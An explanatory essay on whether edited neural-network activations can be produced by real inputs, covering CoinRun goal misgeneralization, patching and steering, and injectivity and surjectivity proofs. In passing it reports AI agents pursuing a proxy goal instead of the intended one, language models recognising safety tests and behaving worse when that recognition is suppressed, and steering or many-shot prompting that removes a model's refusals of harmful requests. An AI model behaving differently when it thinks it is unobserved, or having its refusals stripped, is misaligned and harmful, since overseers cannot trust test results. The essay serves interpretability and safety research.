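# Whether an edited neural activation can be produced by a real input

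## Activation edits and the problem of cues that always occur together

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The numbers at the layers between input and output are the network's activations. In an activation edit, an experimenter changes these numbers partway through a run, before the remaining layers compute the output. Researchers use such edits to find out which internal quantities control a trained network's behaviour, and to ask what the network would do if one feature of its situation were different and everything else stayed the same.

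When a network runs without interference, its activations always come from some input, such as an image or a sentence. There may be no input that would produce an edited set of activations, and then it is hard to say what situation the network is responding to. This is a problem for counterfactual questions of this sort, and it matters most when two cues always occurred together in training, because experimenters then have the strongest reason to separate them artificially.

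### A network in two stages

A network can be split at a chosen layer into two functions, f and g. The first maps an input x to a state s = f(x), and the second maps that state to an output, so an ordinary run computes g(f(x)). An edit replaces s with another state s′, and the experimenter observes g(s′). *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) splits a game-playing network in the same way, writing V(x) = F(A(x)), where A computes a layer's activations and F maps them to V, the network's estimate of its chance of success.

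The split only works if s contains everything that g needs, which is the full state, meaning every value that later computation depends on at the chosen layer. What the full state includes depends on the architecture. The network that Hilton and colleagues studied receives one 64-by-64-pixel image per time step and has no memory, and they had removed the residual connections (shortcuts by which information skips past layers), so the activations of any single layer make up its full state. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a similar agent with a 256-unit memory that carries information from one time step to the next, so its full state also includes the contents of that memory. In a language model, the full state covers every token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model is to go on generating text, the full state also includes the values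 that earlier layers have stored. Editing one layer at one position therefore changes a small part of the full state, and the rest still comes from the original input.

Natural states are the states a network has on ordinary inputs, with no edit. For a game-playing agent, these are the states that game frames produce.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a single coin at the far right. It is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the agent gets the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

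The levels vary, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward on every level, and training on more levels of the same kind would not separate them. "Go right" is a proxy cue, meaning a feature that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the network may have learned instead. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect this to happen when the proxy is easier to learn than the goal, either because it rests on simpler features or because it gives more frequent guidance. Both reasons seem to apply here. An agent can act on "go right" at every step, while the coin comes into view only near the end.

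To find out which of the two their agents had learned, Langosco and colleagues trained them on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin at random accessible spots. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to measure this, since a coin in the middle of a level often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude baseline that cycles through moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap of 3.63 points to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against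 the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues used a cleaner control in their own replication, which had ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each. When they made the coin invisible, the agents' average reward hardly changed.

In training, the coin coincided with the wall at the end of the level as well as with the right-hand direction. Langosco and colleagues' agents have two outputs, a policy that chooses actions and a value estimate (the "critic") that predicts future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate, which was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate peaked just before the wall. So the policy had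 apparently learned "move right", while the critic in the same network had learned something closer to "be at the wall".

The remedy is to decouple the cues by including training examples in which they differ. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. At least in this game, the agents needed little variation.

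Decoupling a goal from its proxy can also test which one an agent pursues, but the test needs a control. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels where the two diverge "distinguishing levels". When an agent scores low on these levels, the paper also checks that it still does well by the standard of the proxy. Without that check, a low score might only mean that the agent had stopped playing competently. Edits need the same control, because if an edited agent acts at random, the experimenter has learned little about its goal.

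### Why edit instead of building new levels

Researchers can separate the coin from the right-hand end in CoinRun without an edit, because the game's code can put the coin elsewhere. Many cues are harder to separate. One example is evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety testers would like to know how a model behaves when it thinks its situation is real, but their tests are not real situations, and a capable model often notices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. A score that high means that readouts of the model's internals tied the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. The post criticises Anthropic for giving hardly any estimate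 of how the recognition changes behaviour.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that researchers at Anthropic adjusted the activations of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. The rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose, reaching 8% in one trial, whereas standard safety tests had found almost no unsafe responses. Whether that 8% describes the model in real use depends on whether real inputs produce activations like the edited ones.

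Moving the coin changes more than the coin's position. CoinRun keeps the agent in the centre of the picture, and Hilton and colleagues note that on standard levels coins never appear in the left half of it. Once an agent has run past a moved coin, the coin is in a part of the image where none appeared during training. A new level is therefore also a somewhat imprecise test, whereas an edit is meant to change one internal quantity and leave the others alone.

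A toy example from Hilton and colleagues shows how such precise edits could reveal a difference between networks that natural states from training cannot. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another adds 3 points for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. The two networks give identical estimates on every training level. Deleting the coin's contribution inside each network while keeping the wall's lowers the first network's estimate by 1 point and the second's by 3.

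All this assumes that the edited layer represents the coin. Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector at the third of their network's five convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns). In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the penultimate layer of a CoinRun agent and suspect that the coin is not represented there. They trained two helpers, on levels with moved coins, to decide when to call in an expert. The helper with access to the raw image called for the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with access only to the agent's penultimate layer called 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. This evidence is indirect, because calling near ledges worked so well that the second helper may not have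 needed a coin signal even if the layer contained one. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, an edit meant to remove the coin at that layer removes something else.

### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit replaces the full state. The experimenter runs the network on a second input x′, saves f(x′), and writes all of it over f(x) during a run on x. The output is then g(f(x′)), which is what the network does on x′ anyway. Nothing of x survives, and the experiment yields no more than an ordinary run on x′ would have. (Matters are different if the replacement comes from elsewhere, for instance from an average over many runs.)

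More often, experimenters replace only some coordinates of the state, such as one layer's output at one position, or one channel (a feature that a convolutional layer computes across the whole image). The edit is called a patch when the new values come from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, writes them into the run on the Colosseum sentence, and measures how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of second sentence determines what varies, so an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would change the language and keep the landmark.

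In CoinRun, one could take the activations from a frame that shows both the coin and the end wall, and overwrite the coin channel with values from a frame that shows neither. Every number in the edited state would come from a real frame, but no training level has an end wall without a coin.

Another method, steering, adds a fixed vector v to the activations, so that s′ = s + λv, where λ sets the strength. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering in language models as adding the vector at every token position. It also describes the usual way to compute v, which is to average the activations over prompts with some property and subtract the average over prompts without it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered a small language model, Qwen3-4B, between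 short-term and long-term options. At layer 22 and strength 50, the relative odds of the long-term completion rose about 3.4-fold. At strength 60, text quality declined, which they interpret as a sign that the straight-line push had moved the activations away from the curved region where the model represents time.

This recipe is hard to apply to cues that always occur together. Suppose an experimenter builds a "coin vector" from ordinary CoinRun frames by subtracting the average state without a coin from the average state with one. Nearly all the frames with a coin also show the end wall, so the vector contains both cues, and adding it doesn't separate their effects. A clean vector would require prompts or frames in which the cues occur separately, but the experimenter resorted to editing because those were missing.

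An experimenter can also set activations by hand to zero, a dataset average, or any other number. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, changing a single activation was enough to draw the agent towards a chosen spot. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that activations patched in from real prompts tend to keep a model closer to its normal range than zeros or averages do.

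Hilton and colleagues used an edit of this kind to blind their agent to buzzsaws, one of CoinRun's obstacles. They altered the weights that read from the layer with the object detectors, which was nearly equivalent to setting the buzzsaw channel to zero. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards stayed about the same, so the edit was clean and successful by the usual standards. But when the buzzsaws were made invisible instead, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. If the edit had put the network in the same states as a picture with no buzzsaw, the two rates would have matched. Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the edit left in place. The edited state therefore lacked the main buzzsaw signal but still contained the secondary ones.

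Would any frame of the game, or any 64-by-64 image at all, put the network in that mixed state? Mishra and colleagues ask the same about steering: whether any prompt gives a language model the activations that the added vector produces. The question applies to every edit except full replacement by a saved run, where x′ is such an input. If some input does produce s′, the experimenter could in principle have used that input and left the activations alone, so it may be unclear what the edit added. If no input produces s′, g(s′) is still well defined, but it is not obvious that it shows how the network would act in a situation it could meet.

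## What it means for an input to reach an edited state

For the agent with the silenced buzzsaw channel, whether an input can reach the edited state depends on which inputs we consider. Perhaps CoinRun never draws a buzzsaw that the main detector misses and the secondary signals pick up, but some strange 64-by-64 image has that effect. The edited state would then be reachable from the set of all images but not from the set of game frames.

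The definition therefore has to name a set of inputs. A state s′ is reachable from a set of inputs X if at least one x in X gives f(x) = s′ when the network runs without any edit. Such an x is a preimage of s′. Reachability comes from control theory, which studies where a given set of controls can take a system. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) applies the idea to language and image models, and its reachable sets also depend on a stated set of permitted inputs, which can include activation steering as well as prompts. Here the set must exclude edits, since otherwise every edited state would be reachable by the edit that made it.

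### Which inputs count

The smallest relevant set of inputs is the training set, which in CoinRun consists of frames from the training levels. A larger set contains every frame the game can draw, including frames from new levels and from levels where an experimenter has moved the coin. The set of all valid images is larger still. A 64-by-64 colour image is a list of 12,288 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has almost 30,000 digits. Nearly all of these images look like static. The largest set allows any real number in each place.

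For language models, a similar series runs from the training text to other text that somebody might write, then to any string of tokens up to the model's maximum length, and finally to any sequence of embedding vectors. (An embedding is the list of numbers the model looks up for a token before its first layer. Each token in the vocabulary has one, and the vectors between them correspond to no token.) Researchers disagree about how much of this series to include. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) analyses which meaningful sentences a model can reach. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that this restriction makes the results hard to use in practice, and they allow every token string, including gibberish.

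Whether an edited state is reachable can depend on which inputs are allowed. One CoinRun edit leaves the end wall and removes the coin. The training inputs probably do not reach that state, but a level with the coin moved elsewhere might. If the edit only halves the coin signal, the input that produces the state may be an image of a half-transparent coin, which is a valid image even though the game cannot draw it. An embedding vector halfway between those of two words can put a language model in a state that no text produces. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the building blocks of modern networks can almost always produce any output from some continuous input, so there may be few states that no continuous input can reach.

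A preimage, meaning an input that produces the edited state, is weaker evidence that the state can occur in practice when it comes from a larger set of allowed inputs. If a game frame produces the state, the agent could encounter that frame. If only an arbitrary sequence of embedding vectors produces it, no user could type that sequence, and feeding it to the model is another edit, made before the first layer.

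A state is also reachable if only one input produces it, however rarely that input occurs. Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable sets by random sampling, so they have to ignore outcomes below some chosen probability. By their formula, if there are ten possible outcomes, 104 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every outcome that has a probability of at least 5%. Such a search would almost certainly miss an outcome that only one unusual input produces, even though that outcome is reachable.

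### Exact and approximate reach

Exact reach requires f(x) and s′ to agree in every number. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the comparison needs a small tolerance. When Nikolaou and colleagues checked whether two prompts ever produce the same state, they counted two numbers as equal if they agreed to about one part in 100,000.

Exact reach is a very strict requirement for text. Steering strength can vary smoothly, but prompts change one token at a time, so the states they produce are isolated points. A prompt that happened to match a steered state at strength 5 would not match the state at strength 5.001, even though the difference would be unimportant. Cheng and colleagues meet the same obstacle with outputs and call it a discrete bottleneck. They accept near misses, so a formality score of one third counts as reached if the model gets within 0.05 of it.

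The same remedy works for states. A state s′ is approximately reachable if some x in the set satisfies ‖f(x) − s′‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖f(x) − s′‖ is the straight-line distance between f(x) and s′, and ε is the largest distance the experimenter will accept. Mishra and colleagues' theorems about steering concern exact equality, and they leave approximate reachability to future work.

How small ε must be depends on g, the part of the network after the edit. Suppose that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states, or in symbols ‖g(s) − g(s′)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖. Mathematicians then call g Lipschitz with constant L. Putting f(x) in place of s gives

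‖g(f(x)) − g(s′)‖ ≤ L‖f(x) − s′‖ ≤ Lε.

Let g be the agent's score for going right minus its score for going left, with Lipschitz constant L = 4, and suppose a real frame produces a state within ε = 0.05 of the edited one. The values of g at the two states then differ by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the edited agent favours right by 0.5, the unedited agent favours it by at least 0.3 on that frame, so it goes right too. If the edited agent favours right by only 0.1, g on the real frame could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the unedited agent could go left or right. The bound guarantees the same choice only when the margin exceeds Lε.

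In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) displaced the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, at a late layer while it wrote a token, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. The displacements ranged up to the full length of the activation vector. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the chosen token had narrowly beaten the runner-up, and in none of the 2,560 trials where it had won by a wide margin. Those trials cover only ten narrow and five wide choices, but five further scenarios gave a similar contrast (542 of 3,640 against 3 of 1,820). Displacements aimed at shrinking the margin changed the text in 43.3% of 360 trials, compared with 2.5% for displacements in the opposite direction. The Lipschitz bound has to allow for the worst direction, so it is usually pessimistic.

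This bound may be too pessimistic to use for a large network. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that standard attention, the operation by which language models pass information between tokens, has no finite L if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a serious limitation, because real inputs are bounded. But a strong steering vector can push activations well outside the range that real inputs produce, and L has to hold there too. Even within a bounded range, L grows with the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, L grew on ordinary text roughly as the fourth root of the length, so a text 16 times longer doubles it. On inputs built to be difficult, L grew as the square root of the length,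 so the same increase would quadruple it. The bounds for successive layers also multiply. If each of 20 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the general bound for all of them is about 3,300, and ε would have to be minute. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a tighter bound for a single attention block, which depends on how the block spreads its attention.

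In experiments, outputs change less than these bounds suggest. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that as activations move in a straight line from one prompt's to another's, the output stays nearly constant for most of the way and changes sharply at a boundary, and the line usually crosses only one. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also treats natural activations as robust to small displacements. A small difference between f(x) and s′ is therefore harmless in the middle of a stable region but can be serious near its edge. An experimenter who has already found x can compare g(f(x)) with g(s′) directly, so the bound is more useful beforehand, for deciding how close a match to look for.

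ε also has to suit the layer. Among the 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared, the two closest final-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. A tolerance of 0.1 would be strict at the last layer, but at the first layer the activations of some entirely different prompts are closer together than that.

### Why matching the output is too weak

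A much weaker requirement is that the input make the network do what the edited network did, so that g(f(x)) = g(s′). If an edited CoinRun agent goes right, every frame on which the ordinary agent goes right would then count as a preimage, whether it shows a coin, a wall or neither.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that many different states can produce the same output. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence, whose next word was obviously "dog". The models always predicted "dog", but the final-layer states for any two passages were at least 3.494 apart in Mistral-7B and 18.913 apart in Phi-4-mini. Bhargava and colleagues could make a language model produce any of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time by placing at most ten chosen tokens before a text. Such a prompt can be found for almost any edited output, so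 finding one is not evidence that an input can produce the edited state.

A prompt can produce behaviour similar to steering while moving the model's activations farther from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues steered a small Llama model so that it stopped refusing harmful requests, then tried to get the same effect by filling the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 to 64 examples the model often complied, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples, and the distance grew as they added more examples.

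### Why the whole state has to match

An input that matches only part of the edited state also doesn't reach it. Patched values come from a real run, so the edited state can look realistic even if no input produces those values together with the rest of the state.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs of points will leave any natural region except a box aligned with the coordinates, because only in such a box can every coordinate vary independently of the others.

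In a language model, the mismatch also extends across token positions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which rewrites the effect of a prompt as an activation edit, points out that a sentence added in front of a prompt changes the activations of all the tokens after it. Matching the edited state at one position is therefore not enough. Mishra and colleagues prove that even if a steering vector makes one position match another prompt exactly, the activations almost surely differ again at the next position. For an agent with memory, a preimage is a whole sequence of frames.

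This limits what local matches can establish. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that under certain conditions, changing one token's activation makes an attention head (one of the units that carry out attention) give exactly the output an extra prompt token would have caused. When the token reading the context changes, the error grows at most in proportion to its distance from the set of cases that match. But they hold the rest of the context fixed and leave equivalence for the whole model open. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when performing the target task. This raised the target answer's score by less than 2% of the increase they got by also patching all the remaining layers, presumably because the later layers still read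 much that the single replacement left unchanged.

### An example with three numbers

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a partial match misleads. Its input has two cues, each 0 or 1: c for a coin in view and w for the end wall in view. Its state has three numbers,

f(c, w) = (h1, h2, h3) = (c, w, cw),

so h3 is 1 only when both cues are present. The agent goes right if h1 + h2 − h3 − 0.5 is above zero, and left otherwise.

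Training contains only two situations. With neither cue, the state is (0, 0, 0), the score is −0.5 and the agent goes left. With both cues, the state is (1, 1, 1), the score is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the agent goes right. An experimenter who wants to know which cue the agent follows starts with the run that has both cues and patches in values from the run that has neither. There are eight ways to do this.

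| Numbers patched to 0 | State | Score | Agent goes | Real input with this state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | right | coin and wall |
| h1 | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | left | none |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | −0.5 | left | none |
| h3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | right | none |
| h1 and h2 | (0, 0, 1) | −1.5 | left | none |
| h1 and h3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | right | wall only |
| h2 and h3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | right | coin only |
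| all three | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | left | neither |

Patching h1, the coin signal, makes the agent turn left even though the wall signal is still on, so the agent seems to follow the coin and ignore the wall. Patching h2, the wall signal, also makes it turn left, now with the coin signal still on, so it seems to follow the wall and ignore the coin. These readings contradict each other, and both are wrong. The agent turns right when it sees either cue alone. A wall without a coin, for example, produces the state (0, 1, 0), which sends it right. The agent therefore doesn't need both cues either, although that would explain both patching results.

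The problem comes from h3, which corrects for double counting. When both cues are present, h1 and h2 add up to 2, and h3 subtracts 1. Patching h1 to 0 removes one count but leaves the correction in place, so the total is 0, as if there were no cue. No real input can produce this state, (0, 1, 1), even with fractional values of c and w, because h3 is the product of h1 and h2 and must be 0 whenever h1 is. Patching h1 and h3 together gives exactly the state for a wall without a coin, and the right answer.

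Patching in the other direction gives a different result. Copying h1 from the run with both cues into the run with neither gives the state (1, 0, 0), which a coin without a wall also produces, and the agent goes right. Copying only h2 works equally well. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if a behaviour needs two components together, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one works and removing one does nothing. Here removing either signal breaks the behaviour and restoring either one brings it back, which fits neither pattern. The single restorations happen to produce reachable states, while the single removals do not.

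The weaker standards of matching fail on this network too. The edited state (0, 1, 1) has a score of −0.5, the same as an input with neither cue, so matching by output would pair a state in which the wall signal is on with a picture that has no wall. The nearest real states, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), are each 1 unit away, and both send the agent right while the edited state sends it left. The score changes by at most √3 per unit of distance and the edited state's margin is 0.5, so only a real state within about 0.29 would be sure to give the same choice.

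The experimenter could hardly have known to patch h3 along with h1. The three numbers are equal in both training situations, so h3 looks like another copy of the coin signal or the wall signal. Seeing that h3 is the product of the two signals requires an input with one cue but not the other, and training contains no such input.

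## Whether a matching input exists

The network with three numbers has only four possible inputs, so a table can show which edited states an input can produce. A large network has too many inputs to list, so one must either prove something about all of them or search for one that works. What has been proved depends on which inputs are allowed. Steering a language model almost never gives activations that text could produce, but some sequence of embedding vectors can always produce them.

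A language model reads strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to a maximum length, so it has a finite number of possible prompts and at most that many reachable states at any layer. Without a maximum length there would be infinitely many prompts, but they would still be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activations can in theory take any real value, and a countable set of points has no volume in a continuous space, just as the whole numbers take up no length on a line. Almost every point in activation space therefore corresponds to no prompt.

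If inputs have a maximum length, there is also a smallest gap between these isolated states, though allowing longer strings can shrink it. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two different sequences that are long enough can have last-token activations arbitrarily close together.

The count doesn't show that a particular edit misses every reachable point, because experimenters don't choose their edits at random. Suppose a model's reachable states were the whole numbers, and an experimenter computed a steering vector of 1 from them. Steering would then turn state 3 into state 4, which another prompt produces anyway. A proof that no input matches an edit has to rule out regularities like this.

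### Two prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou and colleagues prove a related result, that with probability one, any two different prompts give different last-token activations in a decoder-only transformer. In other words, the function from prompts to these activations is injective. Decoder-only transformers are the usual design for language models, and each token position in them draws only on itself and earlier positions. The theorem assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that the model is trained for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

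For the proof, fix two prompts s and s′, let θ stand for all the model's weights, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token activation on s. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Transformers consist of polynomials, exponentials and similar smooth functions, which makes h real-analytic: near every point, a power series gives its exact value. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For example, sin x is not zero everywhere, and its zeros are single points on the line. The function max(x, 0), which many networks use under the name ReLU, is not real-analytic, and it is zero on the whole left half of the line without being zero everywhere.

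It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which s and s′ give different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off everything after the embedding and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ earlier, one can set a single attention head to copy information from the first position where they disagree. So h is not zero everywhere, which means the weights that make s and s′ collide have zero volume and a random draw lands on them with probability zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, with probability one no two prompts collide.

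Nikolaou and colleagues show that this still holds after training, because a gradient step doesn't squeeze a whole region of weights onto the colliding set. The step is a real-analytic map, and the factor by which it stretches or shrinks volume is zero only on a set of zero volume. So after any finite number of steps, the weights still follow a distribution with a density.

The probability here refers to the random initial weights, so the theorem covers nearly every network but cannot show that a particular one is injective. For example, a network that gives two tokens the same embedding is not. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately and to the Adam optimizer, but does not cover ReLU, explicit gradient clipping, or low-precision weight updates. Developers of large models commonly clip gradients and train in low precision,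 so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't apply to most of their models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends injectivity to the output. A model's exact probabilities for all next tokens almost surely correspond to only one prompt, although countless prompts share the same most likely next token.

Injectivity means that at most one prompt produces a given state, which rules out a matching input for many patches. In the Colosseum example, suppose the experimenter overwrites only the activation at "Colosseum", at some middle layer, with the one from "The Louvre is in". A prompt that produced the patched state would also have to produce the unchanged activation at "in", and only the original prompt does that. But the original prompt produces a different activation at "Colosseum", so no prompt produces the patched state.

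The same reasoning covers any edit to one layer that leaves a later position untouched. If the experimenter changes only the last position, the position before it fixes all of the preceding text, and the only candidates left are prompts that end in a different token. For Llama-3.1-8B there are about 128,000 of them. (The argument needs at least one attention layer before the edit. Before that, each position depends only on its own token, and overwriting its activation with another token's is the same as changing the text.)

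### Steered states

Steering changes every position at once, so no untouched activation gives the original prompt away. Mishra and colleagues handle this case by adapting h. Let r̃(s; θ) be the activation in a steered run on s, just before the experimenter adds the vector v at the last position. Their collision function is

g(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r̃(s; θ) + v)‖²,

which is zero when the steered run on s lands exactly on the natural activation for s′. If v = 0, nothing is steered and g equals h, which is not zero everywhere. So g isn't either, and it vanishes only on a set of pairs (θ, v) without volume. For random weights and a random vector, the probability of a match is zero.

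Real steering vectors are not random. The usual difference of averages depends on the weights, so the proof can no longer rely on an independent random draw. A toy case shows what remains to be checked. Suppose five prompts have activations a, b, c, d and e, each a random number. An experimenter averages a and b, subtracts the average of c and d, and adds the result to e. The steered state equals a only if

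e + (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2 = a,

or equivalently e = (a − b + c + d)/2. Five random numbers satisfy that equation with probability zero.

If each set contains only one prompt, then v = a − e, and adding v to e always gives a. The collision function is then zero everywhere and the argument fails. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. They also assume that the prompts in the sets don't all have the same length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The last assumption is doubtful in practice, because chat models wrap every prompt in the same formatting tokens. But the proof seems to need weaker assumptions. In the cases that Mishra and colleagues work out most fully, the argument fails only if all the prompts in one set share a length or final token and all the prompts in the other set share a different one.

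The third theorem shows that a vector built to force a match at one position, such as v = a − e, almost surely fails to produce a match at the next position. There the steered run adds the same vector again and also depends on its own history, which differs from the other prompt's. To match a whole steered text, a prompt would need a new coincidence at every token, each with probability zero.

### Continuous inputs can reach everything

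In an apparent contradiction, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a standard transformer is surjective, meaning it can reach every point of its output space, when its input may be any sequence of vectors.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let g(x) = x + b(x), where b is continuous and always lies between −3 and 3. Suppose we want g(x) = 10. At x = 7, g is at most 10, and at x = 13, it is at least 10. Since g is continuous, it equals 10 somewhere in that interval. The same argument works for any target because b never shifts x by more than 3.

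A layer in a modern transformer computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. However large x is, f receives only inputs of limited size, so its output never exceeds some length M. To reach a target y, Jiang and Haghtalab define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Every value of F lies within a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1, so F maps that ball into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the ball contains a point x* with F(x*) = x*. Rearranging gives x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, so the layer maps x* to y.

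The proof also holds for sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is surjective. Any edited set of activations at a layer, even a nonsensical one, can therefore be produced by some sequence of embeddings of the same length. Using such embedding sequences, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained.

The two results are compatible because they allow different inputs. The function x + sin x takes every real value when x can be any real number, but only separate values when x must be a whole number. Tokens are discrete, like whole numbers, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorems don't apply directly to prompts.

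Even continuous inputs can't produce every combination of activations. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a model that runs on some embeddings, produces a final vector b1, takes b1 as its next input and produces b2. Each layer adds only a bounded amount to the vector passing through it, so no choice of embeddings can put b2 more than a fixed distance from b1. An embedding sequence chosen to match one layer also might not match the rest of the model's state, such as the values that earlier layers have stored.

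### Image networks have too few inputs

For agents that see pictures, counting dimensions gives a further obstacle. The edits in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* act on a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations. The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun, so the frames are again 64-by-64 images with 12,288 numbers. (The sizes fit together, since the network halves the picture's width and height twice before the edited layer.)

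If each pixel value could be any real number, the states that images produce would form a surface of at most 12,288 dimensions in a space of 32,768, like a sheet of paper in a room. Some continuous functions can fill a space with more dimensions than their input has, but a network's functions cannot, because they are smooth or piecewise linear. The surface has no volume, so a state chosen at random almost certainly lies off it.

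This dimension count applies to almost every state, but it can't settle whether a particular state has a matching input. One of the maze edits sets a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. An image that reproduced the edited state would have to change that activation and hold the other 32,767 at their old values, so its 12,288 pixel values would have to satisfy 32,768 conditions. Neighbouring cells of the grid also respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a change that affects one usually affects the others. A solution would be a remarkable coincidence, but the dimension count doesn't rule it out.

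Language models don't have this shortage of input dimensions. Each token position has as many embedding values as activations, so letting the inputs vary continuously can make every state reachable. In the maze network, continuous pixel values would still leave at least 20,480 dimensions uncovered.

An image contains more numbers than a narrow layer of, say, 256 activations, so the dimension count doesn't rule out a matching input, but other constraints can. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so no image can produce a negative activation immediately after one. Jiang and Haghtalab give a similar example, a two-layer ReLU network in which the output weights for one value are all positive, so that value can never fall below a fixed floor. Image networks like these also tend to lack layer normalization, so the surjectivity theorem doesn't help, and they use ReLU, so the injectivity theorem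 doesn't apply either. An edited state in such a network may have no matching input, or many.

### What exact unreachability proves

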